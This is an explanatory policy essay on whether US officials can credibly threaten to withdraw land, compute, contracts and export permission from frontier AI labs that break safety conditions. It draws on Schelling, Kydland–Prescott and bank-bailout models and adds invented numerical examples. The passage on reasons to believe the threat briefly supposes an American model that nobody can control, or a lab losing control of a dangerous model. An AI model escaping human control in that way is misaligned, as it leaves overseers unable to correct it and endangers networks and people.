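# Can governments credibly withhold support from frontier AI labs during the US–China rivalry?

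## What do governments give frontier AI labs, and what could they take away?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Labs are private businesses that depend mainly on investors and customers, but governments also lease out land for data centres, buy the labs' products, license exports and side with the labs against other regulators. US government support has grown since 2025, as the Trump administration has made superiority over China in AI a national-security priority.

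A government could use this support as leverage by making it conditional on safe behavior, such as letting outsiders test a model before release and reporting serious accidents. Meeting these conditions is a burden, so the lab's managers will consider how likely officials are to carry out a threat to withdraw support. They have reason to doubt it, because weakening a leading American lab may help its Chinese competitors.

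State support means whatever a government gives a lab or could deny it, such as a lease on federal land. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else is expected to bear part of the loss, as when a driver squeezes a fully insured hire car into a tight parking space. A threat is credible if whoever made it would still want to carry it out when the time came. A landlord's threat to evict a tenant who stops paying is much more credible when other applicants are waiting than when the building is half empty.

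Time inconsistency arises when the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out later. In a well-known 1977 example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain does best to announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once houses are there, it does best to build the defences, so people who foresee this build houses despite the announcement.

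### Compute

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, needs buildings, electricity and chips, and governments help provide all three. The largest American project, in southern Ohio, is planned to include 10 gigawatts of data centres. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a lease of federal land for it at the former Portsmouth uranium-enrichment plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, a developer that belongs to the Japanese group SoftBank. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes, by an industry rule of thumb (WTOP News, 2026, *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant*). In August OpenAI agreed to rent about 8 of the 10 gigawatts for 20 years (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*).

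Little of the money is federal. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for a faster clean-up of the contaminated Ohio site, and Japan is providing $33.3 billion for gas-fired power under a trade agreement. A second campus, at Paducah in Kentucky, would cost more than $100 billion, which the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes as privately funded. The government mainly helps projects get built faster. The Paducah site, for example, already has industrial water supply, heavy transmission lines and fibre, which shortens construction, according to Investing News Network's *Historic $100B AI Hub Rises on Kentucky Nuclear Site* (2026). Projects also get high-level attention. The commerce and energy secretaries were both deeply involved in the Ohio project, according to Hindustan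 Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*.

The Energy Department controls the lease of federal land to SB Energy's affiliate, but OpenAI leases from SB Energy, so cancelling the federal lease would hurt SB Energy first. It could also hurt the chip maker Nvidia. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, puts Nvidia's reported exposure at up to $105 billion if OpenAI leaves, no other tenant is found and SB Energy has to sell. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings will be on federal land. Forster found that SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private land nearby, and a threat to take back federal land would have little effect on any buildings there.

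The effect of cancelling also depends on when it happens. SB Energy expects to deliver the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and continue building until 2032. If the department cancelled today, OpenAI would lose planned capacity but none of the machines it now uses. Cancelling would do much more harm once the campus is running, but by then the government may have signed away its right to cancel.

Military land shows how that happens. Under the main leasing statute, leases on bases generally last no more than five years and the military can revoke them at will, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). But the secretary of the department concerned may grant a longer term and waive the right to revoke. When the Army offered land on nine bases in November 2026 for power plants with optional data centres, it sought initial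 terms of 25 years, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026). Developers borrow against long leases, and lenders dislike leases that the landlord can revoke.

State and local governments control some of this support, so Washington cannot withdraw it. Pike County, where the Ohio campus will stand, has proposed a 15-year property tax exemption on every building, in return for payments of $1.5 billion if the developer builds all 17 (Pike County 2026). Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the power agreement for Paducah.

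The national laboratories also provide computing power. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department in 2025, and it runs its models on federal supercomputers, including the Venado system at Los Alamos, as part of a government programme called the Genesis Mission. Such memoranda seldom bind either side, so the department could probably withdraw quickly. OpenAI would then lose access to the government's best machines, a loss whose value is hard to estimate, and federal scientists would have to give up or replace the tools they gained.

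Chip policy supports American labs indirectly, by limiting what their Chinese competitors can buy or rent. The Commerce Department decides who gets a licence, and its policy has wavered. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In November it tightened the policy with an interim rule against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps, along with a push in Congress to write tighter limits into the annual defence bill.

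### Contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks for defence. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Pentagon's digital technology and AI office (CDAO, 2025). *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) adds that the contracts run for two years. The Pentagon may spend up to the ceiling but has not promised to. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply civilian agencies with their chatbots for a nominal $1. At that price the labs gain users and goodwill but almost no income.

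An agency that buys from a lab can usually stop quickly. In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's model Claude. Most had to stop immediately, and the Pentagon had up to six months, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Losing its $200 million government contract would have little direct effect on Anthropic's revenue. In February 2026 the company's run rate, which is roughly its recent monthly revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion. The full contract is about 1.4% of that. Spread over its two years, it is worth at most $100 million a year, or 0.7%.

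Market access is worth far more to Anthropic than the Pentagon award. If an official measure drove away customers who provide one-seventieth of the company's revenue, it would lose as much in a single year as the award could ever pay. If a tenth of its sales were abroad (an assumed share), an export ban would cost it $1.4 billion a year, fourteen times the most the award could bring in annually. These figures leave out the value of a defence contract as a reference for other buyers and as a way into classified work. Anthropic was the only AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks when the dispute broke out. Even with a generous allowance for these benefits, permission to sell would be worth far more.

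### Protection

The Commerce Department controls permission to sell abroad by deciding which goods, software and technical data need an export licence. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Neither decision needed a vote in Congress. The department can also act quickly against particular firms. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, to its list of restricted foreign buyers less than four weeks after a newspaper investigation.

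Washington has also tried to shield labs from state law. Broad pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, requires an act of Congress, and Congress has so far declined to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a defeat for the industry (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration then turned to weaker tools. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that would treat some state laws as pre-empted. None of these measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can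 Erase State AI*, 2026), and a later president could reverse the order without Congress.

Informal pressure may have done more. A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue them. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter was probably not the only cause. Still, the White House supported labs here by opposing safety duties for them, which is close to the opposite of making support depend on safety.

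Labs are only partly protected from state regulation. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a tech trade group asked him to veto it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one sponsor of the leading House bill on frontier developers is rewriting it so that it would not override stricter state laws.

Other kinds of protection are harder to measure. The White House recommended in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that defence, homeland-security, commerce and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their models against hackers and disloyal insiders. An agency could suddenly stop sharing warnings, and the lab might not know what it had missed. The US government also puts diplomatic pressure on foreign regulators. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised governments that were thinking of "tightening the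 screws" on American technology companies. Rescue in a financial crisis is the only item on the list that no frontier lab has yet received. OpenAI's finance chief suggested it in late 2025 but quickly retracted the suggestion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.

Much of this support is useless for disciplining a single lab. If Commerce tried to punish OpenAI by loosening its limits on chips for China, it would punish Anthropic and Google equally and help the Chinese developers the limits are meant to slow. Removing the shield against state law would likewise affect every large developer. The last column of the table marks which kinds of support officials could take from a single company.

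| Support | Who decides | How fast it could stop | Could one lab lose it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land and power | Energy Department, or the Army on its bases; states for power agreements | Slowly, after a long lease | Yes, but its landlord and lenders would suffer too |
| National-laboratory partnership | Energy Department | Quickly | Yes |
| Limits on chips for China | Commerce Department; Congress | Weeks | No |
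| Government contracts | The buying agency; the president | At once to six months | Yes |
| Export permission | Commerce Department | Weeks | Yes |
| Shield against state law | Congress; weaker measures by the White House, Justice Department and FTC | Days for an executive order | No |
| Help against model theft | Security and intelligence agencies | At once | Yes |
| Pressure on foreign regulators | White House and trade officials | At once | Mostly no |
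| Rescue in a crisis | Treasury; Congress | Not yet given | Yes |

### Refusing, ending and restricting

People use "withdrawing support" for three different acts, and the difference affects both the cost to the lab and the evidence that officials need.

Refusing means declining to give a lab something it does not yet have. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as one of four federal sites for AI data centres, and it was still praising two plots there that October. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August 2026 the department had turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky and was not accepting the proposals it had asked for. Bidders had wasted some effort, but none of them lost a site, and the department did not have to find fault with anyone.

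Ending support means stopping something the lab already receives, as when federal agencies were ordered to stop using Claude. How easily officials can do this depends on what they signed. They can easily stop a purchase, but would find it very hard to end a 25-year lease with no right of revocation.

Restricting a lab goes further than ending its support. A lab that loses support is in the same position as any company without government business, but a restricted lab is worse off because the government also interferes with its dealings with others. One such restriction is a supply chain risk designation, a finding that bars a supplier's products from federal or defence procurement on security grounds. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law the Pentagon used against Anthropic covers subcontracts as well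 as direct purchases. A software firm could therefore lose customers through a designation even if it had never sold anything to the Pentagon.

Sources disagree about how many customers Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk affects. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that it covered only uses of Claude directly linked to defence contracts and left "the vast majority" of customers unaffected. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) interprets the power more broadly, as letting the government bar contractors, subcontractors and other vendors and affiliates from using the products. A cautious contractor may drop the products before a court settles the question, so the commercial damage can go beyond what the designation legally covers. Restrictions also need a legal basis, which courts can review. Anthropic challenged its designation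 under two statutes, winning on one and losing on the other.

Whether an official has withheld support or imposed a restriction depends on the starting point. Nvidia needs a licence to sell its advanced chips to China, so granting one is a favour and denying one only withholds it. If Commerce began to require a licence before a lab could serve customers in France, where it had sold freely, that would be a restriction, although officials could describe both as decisions about permission. Contracts can blur the distinction too. The Pentagon's two-year awards of July 2025 expire in mid-2027. If the Pentagon lets one lapse, the lab loses the business just as it would through a cancellation, but officials will only have declined to renew.

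## Why might a threat to withdraw support not be believed?

Officials who threaten to cut off a frontier lab have to work to make the threat persuasive, because they could always do nothing and the lab's managers know that. Britain faced a similar problem when it threatened to go to war if Germany attacked Poland, since it could have stayed out. Churchill's promise that the British would fight on the beaches was easier to believe. As the economist Thomas Schelling remarked in *Arms and Influence*, nobody imagined that Churchill had first worked out whether it was worth it.

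Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished two things people call threats. In one, a person announces what he would do anyway, as when a shopkeeper warns that he will match a competitor's price cut. In the other, he threatens something that would hurt him as well. For example, a union might threaten to strike over a few cents an hour, even though the strike would cost its members more than the raise is worth. If the employer refused, the members would do better to keep working. The threat is still worth making, because an employer who believes it will grant the raise to avoid the strike.

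If officials cut off a leading lab, they would lose its help, and perhaps some of America's lead over China, to punish something that has already happened. Making the threat harsher may not help. Because a threat that works never has to be carried out, Schelling saw no harm in a very large one unless its size made people stop believing it. Drivers might not believe a city that threatened to jail them for overtime parking. A lab would probably also doubt a threat to ban it permanently from federal work for filing an incident report a week late.

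Schelling's solution is to give up the freedom to back down. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, including the forfeit, so a seller who knows about the bet must take the $16,000 or lose the sale. This commitment can fail, however, because the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer.

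Governments can do something similar by letting a legislature tie their hands. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing this continually during the five years he worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, and related negotiations. When American officials were free to settle the terms of aid, the other side could expect them to concede rather than break off the talks, but the officials could not concede if Congress had fixed the terms by law and would not meet again in time to change them.

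Very little obliges officials to withdraw support from an AI lab. The departments that provide most of this support can usually continue it after a lab breaks a condition, so a lab seeking leniency needs to persuade only them or the president.

### Good reasons to back down

Even strong, far-sighted officials can struggle to make such a threat believable. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the problem remains when policymakers agree on what they want, know what their policies will do and take the whole future into account. For example, people may settle on a flood plain because they expect the government to build levees, and once they live there, the government is right to protect them.

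Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every manufacturer copy it. But inventors who expected this would not have spent money on research, so governments fix the length of a patent in advance. Kydland and Prescott observed that few people would seriously consider deciding on patent protection after the invention instead. So governments do sometimes solve the problem, when a rule is old and its purpose is widely understood.

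Their two-period version of the argument shows exactly what an official leaves out. Firms make a choice x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second. The government chooses a policy g₂ in the second period, and W is social welfare. (The letters differ from theirs.) An official who decides in the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses g₂ so that

(∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + ∂W/∂g₂ = 0.

A government that could fix g₂ in advance would choose it so that

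(∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + ∂W/∂g₂ + (∂x₁/∂g₂)[∂W/∂x₁ + (∂W/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The additional term measures the welfare effect of firms changing their earlier choices because they expect the later policy. It is zero only if firms ignore future policy or if their earlier choices don't affect welfare.

For a frontier lab, x₁ could be the time it spends testing a model before release, and g₂ the government's decision whether to withhold support from a lab that skipped the tests. By the time the government makes that decision, the model is already out. Withholding support cannot change whether the lab tested the model before release, so the official making the decision considers only what happens from then on. The lab's managers can work this out beforehand. They don't need to predict the official's decision perfectly, because Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea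 of how policymakers will respond to changing conditions.

The official who would have to carry out the threat may also not be the one who made it. According to Kydland and Prescott, policy goes wrong because nothing induces future policymakers to consider how their decisions affect what people do today. A lab will adjust as soon as it expects a friendlier administration, so the threat can weaken before that administration takes office.

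### Soft budgets

Officials who threaten to withdraw support from a troubled organisation often end up giving it more. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. He studied it in socialist economies, where state firms expected the government to cover their losses and so gave little attention to profit. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), he dated the idea to 1976 and objected to applying it only to loss-making socialist firms.

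Economists had mostly explained soft budgets by politics, such as a wish to avoid unemployment. In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) found a cause that would affect even a lender with no political worries. In their model, a bank lends 1 unit to a project without knowing whether it is good or poor. A good project finishes in one period and makes a profit, while a poor one returns nothing unless it receives a second unit.

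Suppose a bank has lent 1 to a project that needs a second loan of 1 to finish, and finishing would bring the bank 1.3 after the cost of supervision (an invented figure). The bank would lose 0.7 overall by lending again and 1 by refusing, so it lends. Managers of poor projects, who gain prestige or perks from finishing, foresee this and apply for loans they would not seek if they expected the bank to stop. The bank would like to promise not to lend twice, but once it has made the first loan, both sides would gain from dropping the promise.

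Dewatripont and Maskin then split the money between two banks. The first bank has nothing left for a second loan, and the second bank cannot see how well the first has supervised the project. To bring the second bank in, the first has to give up part of the return, so it supervises less carefully and the project is worth less. If the second unit of money would now bring in only 0.9, neither bank has a reason to continue, so the threat to stop is credible and managers of poor projects stay away. But lenders of this kind also turn down slow projects that would have paid very well.

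The federal government looks more like the single bank. Dewatripont and Maskin add that the difference between the two systems grows if the single lender cares about the benefit to society as well as its own profit. A government that counts a lab's contribution to national strength therefore has more reason to keep supporting it than a bank would. If responsibility is divided, an agency that gets only a small part of a lab's value loses less by cutting it off, but the White House can overrule that agency.

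According to a footnote in the same paper, threatening managers of poor projects with prison might deter them, but the threat is not very credible if the project can't be finished without them. This fits AI labs particularly well, because the engineers who trained a faulty model may be the only people who can repair it quickly.

In one respect, a condition on support is even harder to enforce than a fixed budget. Dewatripont and Maskin's bank can stop a project by not paying again, but a lab's lease or contract continues unless someone ends it. Schelling described the advantage of holding a position from which only an overt act by the other side can remove you, and a lab with a long lease on federal land has that advantage.

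Most writing that applies these ideas to AI concerns who pays after a disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for a firm's expectation that a government bailout or subsidy will limit its losses, and asks whether the frontier AI industry is too big to fail. However, he puts other distortions first, such as the race for market share and overconfident founders. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents, ideally through a specialised insurer owned jointly by the main developers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research. He also describes liability as a weak deterrent for firms whose assets are too small to pay for the harm they might do. Losing support could still worry such a firm, because it would feel the loss while it is still in business.

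*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), an article on liability for AI harms that cross borders, argues that delay or inaction after an AI incident may be less catastrophic than in a financial crisis or a pandemic, which weakens the case for unconditional public cover. This is a reason to think that governments can be firmer with AI developers than with banks, since a bank run can force a decision over a weekend. But the argument concerns compensation for victims. If officials believe that America leads China by only a few months, the rivalry will still make them feel short of time.

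### Too many to fail

Governments find it easier to let one bank fail than several. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models two banks, a regulator and outside investors who can buy a failed bank's assets but run them less well than bankers would. If one bank fails, the other buys it, and the regulator need not step in. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them, so the regulator must either sell to outsiders, losing some of the assets' value, or bail the banks out, which is often cheaper.

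Banks that expect to be rescued in a general crisis have a reason to make the same investments, so that they would fail together. This makes general crises more likely. The regulator would do better if it could commit to never rescuing any bank, but no one would believe that promise in a general crisis.

The same thing could happen with AI labs. Suppose the government requires an outside safety test before every release. If one lab skips the test, agencies can move their work to the others, but if all of them skip it, there is no complying lab to switch to. A lab that expects its competitors to skip the test therefore risks little by skipping it too. The managers need not agree on this or even intend it, since competition to release models quickly pushes them all to skip the test.

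Labs also have a reason to behave differently from one another. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a bank that survives alone buys its failed competitor cheaply, which rewards it for having invested differently. Similarly, a lab that passed its tests while another lost its contracts would hope to win that business. A large bank has this incentive because it can buy a small one, but a small bank usually cannot buy a large one and does better by copying it. Smaller labs would then be more likely to copy the leader's bad habits.

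The analogy with banks is weaker on this last point, because a small lab can take over a large lab's government contracts without buying the company. The small lab would need enough computing power to serve those contracts, and finding it at short notice is hard, but easier than buying a competitor. Small labs therefore probably have less reason to imitate the leader than small banks do.

The evidence from banking is suggestive. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study of American lending to poorer countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84, in which regional banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones. The hope of being rescued together would explain this, but so would managers' fear of looking foolish alone. Acharya and Yorulmazer leave open which matters more.

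They also consider letting the bank continue while its owners lose most of their shares. This removes much of the reward for failing together, but owners with too small a stake may run the bank for their private benefit. So the regulator cannot always reduce their stake enough to deter them.

### A worked example

A small model puts these arguments together. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers, and comes from none of the works above. Suppose a lab has broken a safety condition and officials must decide whether to withhold support for a while. They do so only if

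v(1 − s)t < H + R.

The left side is what officials give up by withholding support for t months. The lab adds v to the national lead each month, and other American labs can replace a share s of that (the lab's substitutability). The right side is what officials gain. H is the harm they avoid because the lab has to repair the fault before support resumes, and R is the value of deterring later breaches. Let v be 10, H be 15 and R be 10, all in the same units of national advantage.

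| Case | Cost of withholding | Gain from withholding | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, hard to replace (s = 0.2), six months | 10 × 0.8 × 6 = 48 | 15 + 10 = 25 | Give way |
| One lab, easier to replace (s = 0.7), six months | 10 × 0.3 × 6 = 18 | 25 | Withhold |
| One lab, hard to replace (s = 0.2), two months | 10 × 0.8 × 2 = 16 | 25 | Withhold |
| Three labs at once, none able to replace another (s = 0), six months | 3 × 10 × 6 = 180 | 3 × 15 + 10 = 55 | Give way |

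With a six-month cut, officials act only if other labs can replace more than about 58% of the lab's value. If others can replace only 20%, officials act only if the cut lasts less than about three months. The value of s, the share others can replace, is invented, so evidence is still needed on how replaceable the leading American labs really are.

Shortening the cut works less well when three labs are involved. The loss from two months without all three would be 60, still more than the gain of 55. The example counts R once because it treats three simultaneous penalties as a single lesson. Counting R three times would raise the gain to 75, enough to justify the two-month cut but far too little to justify the six-month one.

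The two-month case also assumes that the lab can repair the fault in two months. If the repair takes four, officials would have to restore support to a lab that is still unsafe, and H disappears. The loss of 16 then exceeds the remaining gain of 10, so officials give way again. Short penalties therefore suit faults that a lab can fix quickly, such as a missing report. A badly trained model may take much longer to fix.

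The inequality leaves out the harm that the breach has already done, however large, and so does Kydland and Prescott's official. Once that harm is counted, officials can gain a lot by binding themselves to a penalty that they would not want to impose. Suppose the breach did 60 units of harm that nobody can undo, and that a firm promise of a six-month cut would reduce the chance of a breach from 50% to 10%. Without the promise, the expected loss is 30. With it, the loss from a breach is 60 plus the 23 that officials lose by carrying out the cut (48 − 25), so the expected loss is 10% of 83, or 8.3.

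The lab makes its own calculation. It complies if

q·π·S > c,

where q is the chance that someone detects a breach, π is the lab's belief that officials will then carry out the threat, S is the value of the support it would lose and c is the cost of complying. These are in the lab's money, so they cannot be compared with the units above. Let q be 0.5, c be 10 and S be 100 for a six-month cut. The lab complies if it puts the chance of enforcement above 20%, since 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. A two-month cut reduces S to about 33, and the lab then needs to put that chance above 60%.

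Officials are more likely to impose a short cut in support than a long one, but the lab has less to fear from a short one. If other labs could replace only 20% of the lab's value and the lab were certain of enforcement, a cut would need to last more than about 1.2 months to make it comply. Officials would be willing to carry out any cut shorter than 3.1 months. A cut between those lengths would work, provided the lab can make the repair in that time.

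The range of workable penalties shrinks quickly if breaches are hard to detect. If q falls to 0.2, the cut must last at least three months to deter the lab, which is almost as long as officials would be willing to impose. At 0.15 it would have to last four months, which is longer than they would impose, so no penalty works. Harsh penalties may themselves lower q by giving labs more reason to hide breaches. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes applying the methods of bank supervision to frontier labs, similarly warns that rules that tighten at capability milestones might lead labs to conceal their progress.

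The lab's condition also assumes that a lab which complies will keep its support. The same proposal warns that a powerful regulator could retaliate against labs that have fallen out of political favour. Suppose officials might cut the lab off for political reasons with probability r, whatever it does about safety. Compliance then saves only q·π·(1 − r)·S, because the lab might have lost the support anyway. If r is 0.3, compliance is worthwhile only if the lab puts the chance of enforcement above about 29%, compared with 20% before. Withdrawing support for political reasons therefore gives labs less reason to be safe, even though it makes officials look tough.

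### How labs can weaken the threat

A lab can also change v and s before any breach occurs. The more government work depends on its models, the higher v is and the lower s is, so a lab protects itself by becoming indispensable. Schelling listed other defences for someone who expects a threat. One is to do the forbidden thing before anybody makes the threat, as a lab would by releasing a model while officials are still drafting the condition. Another is to share the risk with others, as OpenAI does in Ohio by renting from a developer that would suffer first if officials cancelled the federal lease, and so would have its own reason to object.

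A lab can also avoid losing support by disputing what the government's condition means. Schelling noted that anyone who wants to back down needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the original commitment, and that the other side can help by supplying one. He thought commitments to a principle were usually more convincing than commitments to a number, but people can also dispute what a principle covers. If a condition requires "adequate" testing before release, a lab's lawyers can easily argue that its testing qualified, and officials who would rather continue support will be glad to agree.

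### Reasons to believe the threat anyway

An unsafe lab can also be a liability in the rivalry with China. If poor security let half the value of a lab's work leak to Chinese developers, its contribution to the national lead, v, might fall from 10 to 5. The loss from withholding support for six months would then be 5 × 0.8 × 6 = 24, just below the gain of 25, so officials would act. H could also be much larger if a lab lost control of a dangerous model. In the original case, where the lab is hard to replace and support is cut for six months, officials would act once H passed 38.

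This argument appeals to people who care about the rivalry as well as those who care about safety, because an American model that nobody can control could damage American networks whoever is ahead. One anonymous contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that a developer invests too little in safety because it stands to gain trillions from automating the economy and would not have to pay for a catastrophe. The contributor added that this also endangers everyone who works at the other labs. The survey did not test these claims, but if they are right, other labs might support a penalty, even one that could later apply to them.

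The argument has two limits. H counts only the harm that withholding prevents, so if the lab would fix the fault anyway, or officials can order it to, cutting off support prevents no additional harm. Withdrawing some kinds of support would make matters worse, since a lab with poor security needs more government help against hackers. The argument also depends on officials recognising the danger in time. A stolen model or a serious accident is easy to recognise as a security problem, but a skipped test may look like a paperwork lapse until something goes wrong.

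Officials who expect to deal with labs for many years have another reason to be firm. Schelling pointed out that a party can make a threat credible by showing that backing down would lose it more in later negotiations than it would gain in this one. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than an ordinary motorist because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. The government is in a similar position because several labs are watching how it treats each of them. R stands for what the government gains in later negotiations by being firm now. In the original case, R would have to be at least 33 to make officials act, more than three times the assumed value. That is possible if one firm decision would make several labs comply for years.

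Schelling noted that a reputation for firmness depends on other parties seeing both the original demand and the outcome. If officials put a safety condition in a classified contract, the other labs may never learn that someone broke it or how officials responded. Officials who face the consequences of being firm may also leave office before labs' behaviour improves, so their successors get the benefit. Repeated dealings therefore help most to make a threat credible when the conditions are public and the same agency enforces them for a long time.

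Finally, a lab may comply without being sure that officials would act. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling (1980) criticised people who thought that the Russians either expected a trip wire to work or expected it not to, ignoring the probabilities in between. A frontier lab's managers are probably also unsure, because they do not know exactly how officials value the lab. Suppose they think that the share of its value that others could replace is equally likely to be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Officials would carry out a six-month cut only if the share were above about 58%, so the managers put the chance of enforcement at about 36%. Officials would probably give way, but the lab still complies because it needs only a 20% chance of enforcement to do so.

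Officials can deter a lab even if they would probably back down, as long as the penalty is large and the lab cannot tell whether they would enforce it. This works best before any lab has tested them. When a lab does break the rules, officials must either enforce the penalty or back down, and backing down gives other labs some evidence of how much officials value a leading lab. If those labs then put the chance of enforcement at, say, 15%, the same six-month threat no longer deters them.

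## What would cutting off one American lab cost in the rivalry with China?

By most measurements made in 2026, the best American AI models are four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Officials who worry about losing that lead have a reason to go easy on a lab that breaks a safety condition. But several American labs share the lead, and the top one usually has another close behind it. America could probably keep most of its lead after losing any one lab, but not after losing all of them.

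### How officials describe the race

The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race". The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government, to evaluate leading Chinese models, according to its parent agency, the standards body NIST. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, said America was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "really, every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes this remark and disputes it.

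In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. President Trump disagreed, telling reporters on 13 September that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A week later Sacks, by then out of government, wrote that a pause "would hand the frontier to China" (full post in Financial Express, *From 'hoax' to 'AI Force'*). After talks with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump accused Beijing of wanting to hold America back and refused to slow AI development (Antena 3, *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*). On 29 September he said that America was "leading by a lot" and that there would probably be no second place (Mint, *Trump's AI game plan*).

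Sacks thought America's lead over China was small and Trump thought it was large, yet both opposed slowing down. Officials can oppose it because a small lead is easy to lose or because a large one is worth keeping. Evidence that America is further ahead than they think might therefore not make them much firmer with a lab.

But all of these statements respond to proposals to slow the whole industry, not a single lab. Earlier in 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, so a lab's managers could not safely conclude from his September remarks that he would never cut off one company.

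### Who disputes the race

Many people who study Chinese AI think Washington exaggerates the danger of falling behind. Zilan Qian researches Chinese AI and its regulation at the policy institute GovAI. On a trip to Washington, Qian kept hearing that America needed a bigger lead before it could comfortably slow down, but nobody could say how big. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that no lead will be big enough while people treat every Chinese strength as a sign that America is about to lose.

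Electricity is one example. China generates about twice as much as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. Talent is another. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian's evidence about officials' attitudes is thinner, since it comes from conversations on one trip and from Washington's policies.

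Others think China is catching up. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes the gap as closing quickly and puts China ahead on some indicators. Its main example is Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, which nearly matched Anthropic's best model at a much lower price. When Businessweek had several models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop, Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 $48.99. An American start-up, Polsia, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model.

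Price matters if the race is about whose models the world uses. But it is a weak reason to spare any particular American lab, because customers can also choose other cheap American models, such as OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, which built the coffee site for $4.35.

### How far behind is China?

The usual way to measure the gap is to find the American model that a new Chinese model matches on a set of tests and count the months between their release dates, so the estimate depends on which tests are used.

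CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, with American models in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so developers had less chance to train on the questions.

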